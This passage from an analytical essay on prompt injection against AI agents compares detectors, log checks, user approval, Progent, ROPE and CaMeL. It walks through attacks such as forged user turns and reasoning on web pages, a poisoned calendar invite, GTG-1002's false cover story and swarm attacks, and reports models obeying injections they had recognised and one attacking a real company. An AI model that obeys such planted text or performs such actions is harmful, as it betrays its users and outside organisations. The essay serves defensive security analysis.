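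- Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves from the user's task to the outside text.
- An exposure probe by Dong and colleagues estimates whether the agent has just met an injection.
- J-lens, a method from Anthropic, reads out concepts that the model could put into words, and the test looked for concepts related to attacks.
- PIShield separates clean prompts from injected ones using the activations at the last token.

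The table shows how often a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, with 50% as chance.

| Detector | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 94.9% | 69.1% | 88.7% | 63.6% |
| Exposure probe | 87.3% | 81.2% | 85.5% | 61.5% |
| Role probe | 82.2% | 63.1% | 80.2% | 75.7% |
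| J-lens | 75.3% | 85.0% | 51.9% | 78.8% |
| PIShield | 63.7% | 89.8% | 82.1% | 98.0% |

PIShield and J-lens were best at finding attacks that had failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the model can easily represent a blatant injection as an attack, and can therefore easily reject it. Attention Tracker and the two probes did better on attacks that had succeeded, which are the ones an operator most needs to detect.

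Recognising an attack doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite Dong and colleagues' study of 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B encountered an injection and the exposure probe flagged it. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

The role probe's scores are too low for it to work alone. Gupta and Tembey, who work for a security company, didn't set a detection threshold, so their results don't give a false-alarm rate. If 10 of 100,000 texts were injections, thousands of harmless texts could score higher than a typical attack, even with Attention Tracker's 94.9%. Gupta and Tembey also didn't test attacks adapted to the detectors. According to Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, another team tested such attacks on Attention Tracker,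 and adding only separator tokens made it miss every attack on one benchmark.

There is better evidence that the signal exists. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same sentence, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise. They varied the quotation marks separately and tested their probe on prompts that reversed the link between quotation marks and role found in its training data. The probe still ranked an instruction above data about 92% of the time on both models, while a classifier that used only length, position, punctuation and format scored 51%.

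So these models did represent whether the user wanted the sentence carried out. However, the prompts didn't misrepresent what the user wanted or who was speaking, so the result doesn't contradict Ye and colleagues. Yu and colleagues also tried to use the signal to prevent attacks. In a controlled test, editing one model's internal state reduced attack success from 46% to 26% without harming ordinary tasks, but edits fitted to one kind of source worked poorly on others. The attacks were again fixed in advance.

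All of these methods need access to the model's internals. A company that rents a closed model can't run them, although the model's provider could.

### Checking a request against the log

The forged turns on the hotel's page create a false conversation history that doesn't match the software's log, which contains one user message and no reply yet. The software could easily find the mismatch if it could detect which history the model was acting on.

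One way to detect a false frame would be to make the model quote the user's request for each risky action. Before the agent sends an email, for example, the software could require this quote and search for it in the log's user messages. A request for a passport scan that appears only in a tool message would fail this check, so the software would block the email. The software could also ask the model how many messages the user has sent and compare the answer with its own count. Deng and colleagues' round-counting test used much the same mismatch to find weak models, but it could also be used for defense.

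Comparing the history a message claims with the agent's log should catch forged user turns, and also forged reasoning if the software keeps the model's real reasoning. The check applies Goffman's point about the history that people and objects carry with them, since an attacker can describe a false past but can't insert it into the log. This is an inference from how agents work, not a result from a published test.

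The model still has to answer the software's question, and an attacker could tell it what to say. The page might instruct the agent to quote the request for a summary whenever anyone asks what authorized an action. The software would find that quotation in the log, but would have to judge whether a request for a summary justifies sending an email. A program can't easily do that, and a second model asked to do it could also be deceived.

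Two systems avoid the question by checking the tool call itself. In Progent, a model writes rules for what the agent may do, based on the user's request, and an ordinary program checks each call against them. ROPE allows a sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment, only if its value can be traced to the user. The user in the hotel session never typed the attacker's email address, so ROPE should block the message however the page is worded.

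Both did well in the AutoDojo tests. Ma and colleagues report that attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time on every kind of task, even with rewritten injections, and that scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most seven points. Ma and several co-authors also designed ROPE, so an independent test of it would be useful.

Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent security, tested Progent with a small open model and found that attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then attacked the weakest part of the system, the model that writes the rules, by describing the malicious action as a necessary step that someone had already approved. Attack success fell further, to 2.6%, perhaps because the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Task completion under attack dropped from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. The results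 are preliminary and haven't been peer reviewed.

A correct log won't expose every false frame. The false Slack policy presents its steps as part of the user's task, so an agent could cite a genuine user request to justify them. GTG-1002's operators really were the user, so a correct log would attribute their instructions to the user. The log may also be wrong from the start, as when the Cline bot's software pasted a stranger's issue title into the developers' instructions. Narisetty and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a user copies hostile text into the chat and the software records it as her own words.

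### Asking the user

The software can also stop before a risky action and ask the user, ideally through a channel the agent can't write to. For the hotel session, a message on her phone might show the recipient's address and the name of the file. These details should come directly from the tool call, because the attacker may have influenced the model's own explanation of the action, and the user would then be relying on false information to judge it.

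Asking the user gives the decision to someone who is harder to deceive about one important fact, because she knows whether she asked for the email. In the calendar attack, a question about the boiler would have puzzled a user who had asked only about her meetings. It would also have alerted her that something was wrong, which is how discreditation starts. A filter that silently deletes a page stops the attack but leaves her unaware of it.

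The passport scan is a harder case because hotels do ask for identification, and the attacker's address may look like the hotel's. The separate channel guarantees that the question is genuine, but the user may still approve the message without examining the question. She may assume that the agent found a requirement she had missed, supplying an innocent explanation as the Austrian fraud victims did.

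Asking too often makes this worse. Narisetty and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without considering them because there are so many. The filter in the invented example would probably cause this if the software passed every alarm to a user, because more than 99 in 100 would be false and she would learn to say yes. It would be better to ask only about serious actions that she didn't clearly request.

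Some tasks require an agent to act on an outsider's text, such as when a user asks her agent to read an email and add any meeting to her calendar. According to Narisetty and colleagues, current systems handle such tasks by asking the user to approve the action, and no one has a principled account of which of these tasks can be secured. They suggest that tests should measure how often a defence asks for approval. Tests can also take the cautious approach of assuming that the user approves everything. Progent's designers did this in one of their own tests, and attack success stayed between about 0.5% and 4.2%.

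### The cost of suspicion

Developers can train the model itself to resist injections instead of adding a detector. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways it might do this. It might identify the text as coming from a web page and treat it as information, or it might recognise a familiar attack, such as a request to upload a file of secrets. They think current models rely mainly on the second.

Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that the injections people wrote for one public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To find out whether these models consider where an instruction comes from or just recognize what attacks look like, the team built 100 scenarios in which the injection has a harmless goal. A model that refuses only dangerous requests would have no reason to resist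 these injections. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session, and the injection tries to make the agent record someone's vital signs in a health app.

The attacking agents worked in teams that followed different strategies, shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. In their strongest set-ups, they succeeded against even the most robust models tested, and every target resisted less as the attacking model became more capable. The models therefore hadn't learned to ignore every instruction in a tool result. But this attack differed from the contest entries in its goals and its strength, so the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the result. The researchers had also turned off the defences that Google runs outside the model.

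Attacks that need fewer attempts also work on slightly older models. Wang and colleagues' program builds a library of strategies from earlier targets and makes about ten attempts at each new task. It succeeded on 13 of 21 test tasks against GPT-5.1 and 9 of 21 against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Attackers can succeed far more often just by repeating their attempts. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success about 99% of the time. The lower result suggests that the model consistently resisted some of the attacks, so the paper's description of such a failure rate as climbing towards certainty goes further than these figures support.

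More training would presumably lower these rates, but Ye and colleagues argue that a model that can't tell who is speaking can't limit its suspicion to forged text, so it has to doubt everything that looks similar. If it learns to distrust requests to upload files, it will also hesitate when its user wants a file uploaded. The decision then depends less on the user's authority and more on the model's judgment of what is safe. For example, the agent may refuse to send a traveller's passport to a hotel even when she really does need it sent.

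Distrust has less visible drawbacks when it applies to reasoning. A model that doubts forged reasoning also uses some of its capacity to check its own, and may reject a conclusion it actually reached. Developers read a model's reasoning partly to understand why it acted, and Ye and colleagues point out that the reasoning explains the model's actions less reliably if the model no longer consistently acts on it.

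They argue this without measuring the drawbacks. The AutoDojo results on lost tasks show a similar effect in filters, which are separate from the model. The argument applies only to suspicion based on appearance. Someone who judges letters by their tone will doubt many honest ones, and could avoid this by phoning the supposed sender instead. Likewise, a model that can reliably tell where text came from could be strict with web pages and still trust its user.

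### CaMeL and limits on the damage

Detection has to succeed while the attack is under way. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) takes a different approach with CaMeL, a system designed to stop an attack from causing harmful actions even if it deceives the model.

CaMeL separates planning from reading. One model sees the user's request but no outside text, and it writes the steps as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads outside text when the program needs something from it, but it can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. It checks these records against a security policy before any tool call.

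For the hotel session, the program would open the page, pass the text to the second model for a summary and show the result to the user. The forged request for a passport scan reaches only the second model. That model may be convinced that the user wants the scan sent, but it has no email tool, and the program has no step that sends email.

Suppose the user instead asks the agent to email the hotel about parking, using the address on the hotel's web page. Now the program does send an email, and the attacker may have changed the address. The interpreter's record shows that the address came from the web, so the policy can block the message or require the user's approval. In Goffman's terms, the second model remains contained, but the system's design removes most of what the fabricator could gain from deceiving it.

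According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of the original results, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. In an independent test of ten defences, Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of five models it also caused the largest drop in performance on ordinary tasks.

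Rewording an injection shouldn't help against CaMeL, because the interpreter's checks don't depend on wording. Ma and colleagues add that the policy must be correct. Someone has to decide which sources may supply a payee or a recipient, and if the policy allows too many, the interpreter will accept values from sources that should have been excluded.

CaMeL's designers also demonstrated two ways to leak information without breaking the system's rules. In one, private data influences which steps the program takes, and an observer can infer the data from those steps. In the other, an attacker triggers an error that reveals information. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) traces part of this difficulty to Python, whose error handling and loosely defined data types make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

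Ordinary isolation is simpler. A company can run an agent on a separate machine without access to private files or most of the internet. If the isolation works, it limits the damage from every kind of mistake, including when a model takes a real network for an exercise. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if the agent is allowed to send email, an injection can still make it send out sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can check where the data in that message came from, so the two methods work well together.

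Using CaMeL requires rebuilding an existing agent, whereas Progent can run as a layer in front of an unmodified one. Neither protects the user from false text. The second model's summary might include the line "Guests must email a passport scan to this address before arrival", and CaMeL would display it because the program was supposed to show a summary. CaMeL's stated aims explicitly exclude this kind of harm. The agent can't send the scan, so the attacker now has to deceive the user into sending it.

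## What the cases share, and whether the model is deceived

In every case so far, a model acted on a false reading of its situation. The cases differ in what was false, who arranged it and who was harmed. Where researchers only demonstrated an attack, the table lists the people a real attacker would harm.

| Case | What was false | Who made it | Who was contained | Who was harmed | What could have discredited it |
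|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged turns on a web page | The turn boundary and the history | Someone able to edit the page | The agent | The user | The software's log of messages |
| Text declared to be the user's | The speaker | Someone able to edit the page | The agent | The user | The record that a tool supplied the text |
| Forged reasoning on a web page | The model's own reasoning | Someone able to edit the page | The agent | The user | A stored copy of the real reasoning |
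| Calendar invitation | The speaker and the end of the event list | The sender | Gemini and, briefly, the user | The user | A question to the user about the boiler |
| Cline's issue title | The speaker | The person behind "glthub-actions" | The bot, then people who installed the release | Cline and those people | The misspelt account name |
| GTG-1002's cover story | The operators' employer and purpose | The operators | Claude | The organisations under attack | Those organisations, or a view of all the small jobs together |
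| Disguised alignment test | The setting | The testers | The model | Nobody | Signs of staging |
| Misconfigured hacking exercise | The setting | Nobody | Nobody, strictly speaking | Outside organisations | No fabrication, but the systems' owners could have corrected the mistake |

The most important distinction for a defender is whether the falsehood is about the conversation or the world outside it. Forged turns, false speakers and forged reasoning contradict records that the surrounding software can protect from the attacker, but GTG-1002's cover story was about the outside world and contradicted nothing in the log.

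The deceived party and the harmed party also tend to be different. The Austrian phone buyer was both, so he had the rear light in his hands and good reason to question it. An agent may have equally strong evidence in its input but loses nothing by ignoring it, while the person harmed has usually never seen the false text.

Intent also matters, mainly for how well a defence holds up. The misconfigured exercise and GTG-1002's cover story both led models to attack real organisations as part of a supposed test. A simple fixed check can work well against mistakes such as a wrongly connected network, which stays the same until someone repairs it, but badly against attackers, because they change their story when a check stops them.

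### The model mistakes who is speaking

Goffman's definition of a fabrication requires a false belief. If models have no beliefs, most of the attacks in the table are closer to picking a lock than to fooling a guard. Researchers have described what happens inside the model in three ways, and only one comes close to a description of deception.

Ye and colleagues hold that the model gets the source wrong. Earlier studies had found that models often gave the same output when researchers swapped instructions between roles. This could mean that the models misread the roles, or that they read them correctly and ignored their ranking. Ye and colleagues say their probes settle that the models misread the roles. They also use the language of belief freely, writing that if you tell a model in plain text which role you want, "it believes you".

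If they are right, changing the cues about who is speaking should change the model's behaviour even when the request stays the same, and the quality of the attacker's arguments should matter little. A model that identified sources correctly should also resist attacks it had never seen, however the attacker worded them.

Their evidence comes from four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Their method assumes that each role corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. They defend this assumption by pointing out that real tags, imitated style and plain declarations all move text in the same direction, and that this direction also predicts whether attacks succeed.

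### The model notices and obeys anyway

A model could also detect a conflict between its instructions and still follow the wrong one. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with harmless formatting rules instead of attacks. The study combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules. In one example, the system message asked for at least ten sentences, and the user asked for a blog post about Japan in fewer than five. Swapping which rule came from the system and which came from the user brought the total to 1,200 prompts. The study also included longer, more realistic versions.

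The six models, all from 2024, obeyed a single rule 75 to 91% of the time. When the rules conflicted, they followed only the system's rule in 10 to 46% of cases on average. Telling the model that it must always follow the system's rule often helped, but the best result was only 63.8%, for GPT-4o on the simple prompts. Newer models probably do much better, judging by GPT-6 Sol's reported score for keeping to the hierarchy.

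Llama-3.1-70B mentioned the contradiction in 20.3% of its replies, but then followed the user's rule more often (37.7%) than the system's (30.7%). The smaller Llama did worse, following the user's rule 50.3% of the time and the system's 20.4%. GPT-4o mentioned the contradiction in 12% of its replies and then followed the user's rule only 0.7% of the time, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training in the instruction hierarchy.

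The Llama results may not be as clear a case of noticing and obeying anyway as they look, because a model can notice that two instructions clash without knowing which has more authority. The models also had strong preferences about content. When the team put both rules in the user's message, every model favoured lowercase over capitals and ten or more sentences over fewer than five. A model that follows the user's rule may therefore do so only because it favours that rule's content.

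The team then put both rules in one user message and, instead of using roles, attributed each rule to a source such as a CEO or an intern. The models followed the higher-status source more often than they had followed the system message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the system's rule in 20.3% of cases but the rule backed by a large majority in 53.2%. The order of the rules accounted for much of this, since the model followed the majority's rule in 75.6% of cases in one order and 30.8% in the other.

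These phrases had an effect because the model gave weight to a claim in the text about status. Misreading a role tag can't explain the effect, because both rules came from the user. An attacker can make a claim about status without posing as the user, as in the false Slack policy.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, looked for the same conflicts inside Llama-3.1-8B, using an enlarged set of 120,000 prompts. A probe could predict fairly early in the model's computation which rule the reply would obey. Zeng also measured how far the words of each rule raised or lowered the score of the first word in the reply. The two rules pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of the system–user conflicts and 16.4% of those between a majority and a minority. Within these cases, the system's rule was the one favouring the chosen word only 10.9% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the majority's. (The paper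 gives the last two figures as shares of all prompts, which can't be right for the larger one.)

Zeng takes this to mean that the model detects system–user conflicts more often but fails to resolve them in the system's favour. That would support the view that the model notices the conflict and obeys anyway. However, "detects" overstates the result, which is that two pieces of text pushed one score in different directions. The measurement doesn't show that the model knew which piece was the system's.

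### Learning the wrong sign of a role

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can seem to respect roles without using them. They gave GPT-3.5 a system message that limited what it could do and a user request it should refuse. They added an order to ignore the limits, sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the system message. A model that follows the hierarchy should refuse when the order is in the user's message and comply when it is in the system message.

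The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the order was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message, so the role made some difference. After training on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, respectively. The trained model had apparently learned to refuse a suspicious phrase wherever it appeared. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test that put attacks only in user messages.

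The team also trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the model had to treat the user's text as data. Afterwards the model resisted many attacks, but its answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. It had learned to treat some kinds of task as instructions. After they corrected this with more examples, the model treated the words nearest the start of the input as if they came from the system message.

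In one test, the system message told the model to check for a password, and the user's message was meant to make it answer with a different word, such as "apple". The model passed every time when the password instruction came first, but less than half the time after the team put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before it.

The added sentences might have distracted the model, so the researchers also changed only the position numbers, which mark each token's place in the sequence. Moving the password instruction further from the start in this way also weakened it. This fits the idea that the model was using position to identify the speaker, and matches what Ye and colleagues found about system text. Distance might also weaken any instruction, whoever gave it. But when Wang and colleagues then trained the model with a gap in position numbers between system and user text, it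 became much better at keeping the roles apart.

### There is only the next token

A more sceptical view is that the model has no beliefs about its situation and so cannot misperceive it. The closest published statement is in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director at the NCSC who is concerned more with security than philosophy. He writes that a language model doesn't understand text as a person does, and that defences that mark or prioritise instructions try to impose the ideas of "instruction" and "data" on a technology that only predicts the next token.

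The evidence supports the claim if it means that no mechanism forces the model to keep instructions and data apart. Saying that models contain no usable difference between the two would be too strong, because Yu and colleagues found such a difference in two ordinary models, and ASIDE builds in one that affects what the model obeys.

The more modest claim is compatible with both other accounts because it describes the same events at a lower level. A chess program only does arithmetic, but we can correctly say that it is defending its queen. The question is whether describing what the model "takes" the text to be helps us predict what it will do.

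### Which results separate the accounts

Misperception better explains attacks that imitate a role. The same command succeeded far more often when gpt-oss-20b represented it more strongly as the user's, and absurd forged reasoning worked about as well as plausible forged reasoning. If the model had identified the source correctly and obeyed out of deference or persuasion, the content of the text should have mattered more.

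However, noticing an attack doesn't always stop a model from going along with it. In the study by Dong and colleagues, Qwen3-8B often recognised the risk but did nothing to defend itself. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had recognised as real. Conversely, gpt-oss-120b showed high Userness for user-style text in tool output but seldom obeyed the fake user command. Misperception is therefore neither necessary for a harmful action nor enough to cause one.

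There is still no direct test, which would change Userness inside an ordinary model. In a related experiment, Zeng added the difference between majority–minority and system–user conflicts to a model's activations, trying to make it obey the system more. Zeng asked for the capital of China, with one role demanding fewer than five words and the other more than thirty. The answers became shorter whichever role had asked for brevity. Zeng concludes that the change strengthened instruction-following in general, but it may only have shortened the answers, which a random change sometimes did too.

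### How much belief a fabrication needs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having them. By that standard, we can reasonably say that an agent believes its user asked for a file if treating it as having that belief predicts that it will send the file. Someone might also require a belief to be stable and to fit with what else the system accepts, and models meet these requirements less well. Claude Mythos 5, for example, read the same evidence differently depending on what else was in its input.

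Goffman's scheme can work with something weaker than belief. In a passage that Manning quotes, Goffman describes deception as work done to ensure "incorrect assumptions", and a vending machine can embody an assumption without believing anything. It registers a metal disc of the right size and weight as a coin. Without deciding what the machine believes, we can ask which features of a coin it checks, who can copy them and what else would expose the disc.

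An attack on a model can count as a fabrication in this limited sense if someone deliberately produces a false reading of the situation and the model acts on it. Some of Goffman's account doesn't apply to models. People who see through a swindle remember it and may distrust the swindler for years, but a model ordinarily starts its next session without that knowledge. It also has no known equivalent of the shame the Austrian victims felt.

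A reader who thinks deception requires belief in the full sense can still find human victims of fabrication in the table, such as the calendar user and the people who installed the unauthorised Cline release. That reader would regard the forged text on the hotel's page as tampering with a machine.

### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older description of such attacks that doesn't depend on belief. Hardy tells a nearly true story in *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file in the same directory, and the compiler wrote the debugging notes over the billing records.

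The user gave the compiler a genuine file name through the proper channel, the compiler ran as written, and nobody imitated anyone. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, one from the user and one from the company. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using when it opened a file.

His solution was to replace names with capabilities, which identify a file and also carry permission to use it. The user would have to supply a capability for the debugging file and wouldn't have one for the billing file. Programming the compiler to reject the billing file's name would have been a poor substitute, because the directory contained other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there.

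The hotel agent is in a similar position because it reads a stranger's text while holding the user's permission to send email. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He recommends a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. The agent would lose the email tool once it opened the hotel's page, so the wording of the page would matter much less.

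The confused deputy is a better explanation than fabrication of why an injection can do so much damage, and it also covers attacks that deceive nobody. But the hotel agent had the same email permission however the attacker wrote the page, so the comparison can't explain why some versions of the page succeed much more often than others. It also fits GTG-1002 poorly, because the operators instructed Claude directly, as its user, and lied about their employer and purpose to get help that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse.

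### Social engineering

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack as a kind of social engineering, which means misleading or pressuring people into doing something harmful. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly fit this description. Its example is an email about a company restructuring that lists plausible office chores, says the reader's assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles, and asks it to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. In a test where the user had asked for research on that day's emails, the attack worked half the time.

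According to OpenAI, filters usually miss attacks like this because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. The company suggests treating the agent like a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will invent a missing refund or threaten the worker, so the employer caps refunds instead of expecting perfect judgement. ChatGPT has a comparable limit called Safe Url, which looks for attempts to send information from the conversation to a third party. When it detects one, it shows the user what would be sent or blocks the transmission.

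This comparison covers pressure, which the idea of fabrication does not. A customer who truthfully says he will complain to the manager may get an undeserved refund, even though the worker has no false belief about the situation. The comparison also fits the effect of CEOs and majorities on the models in Geng and colleagues' tests, since authority and majority opinion are familiar influences on people.

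The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that the comparison with scams is misleading, because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI has to fix. It says the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that we should accept gullible agents because people are gullible too.

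The objection is strong for forged turns and forged reasoning. A customer can lie to a service worker, but he can't insert his words into the worker's own earlier thoughts. The objection is weaker for the restructuring email, which could also fool a new employee. The comparison also doesn't have to shift the burden to users, since setting a cap on refunds is the employer's job.

Fabrication is a more specific description than social engineering of what the attacker has falsified, and so of where to find evidence against it. It also covers benign tests, which would be odd to call social engineering attacks. But either rival description is more useful for deciding how much an agent should be allowed to do.

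### Injections that imitate nobody

Many injections aren't fabrications even on the weaker reading of belief. David C describes a job applicant who hides text in his CV telling the recruiter's system to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. The applicant conceals the text from people but doesn't disguise it as anyone's message. Early attacks could be as simple as putting a direct instruction to AI agents in a Wikipedia article, and OpenAI says models often followed such instructions "without question".

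A model may still mistake such an order for the user's because of its style. But the applicant needn't have meant to pass for anyone, so the model could be wrong about the speaker without the applicant having fabricated anything. The model may also obey without considering who gave the order, as a driver may brake when a stranger shouts "Stop!" without considering who is shouting.

Attackers can also exploit authority that the user has actually given away, as when she tells her agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The agent may correctly identify who added a harmful item and still carry it out. Hardy's compiler is the best comparison, because the user has lent her authority to anyone who can write on the list.
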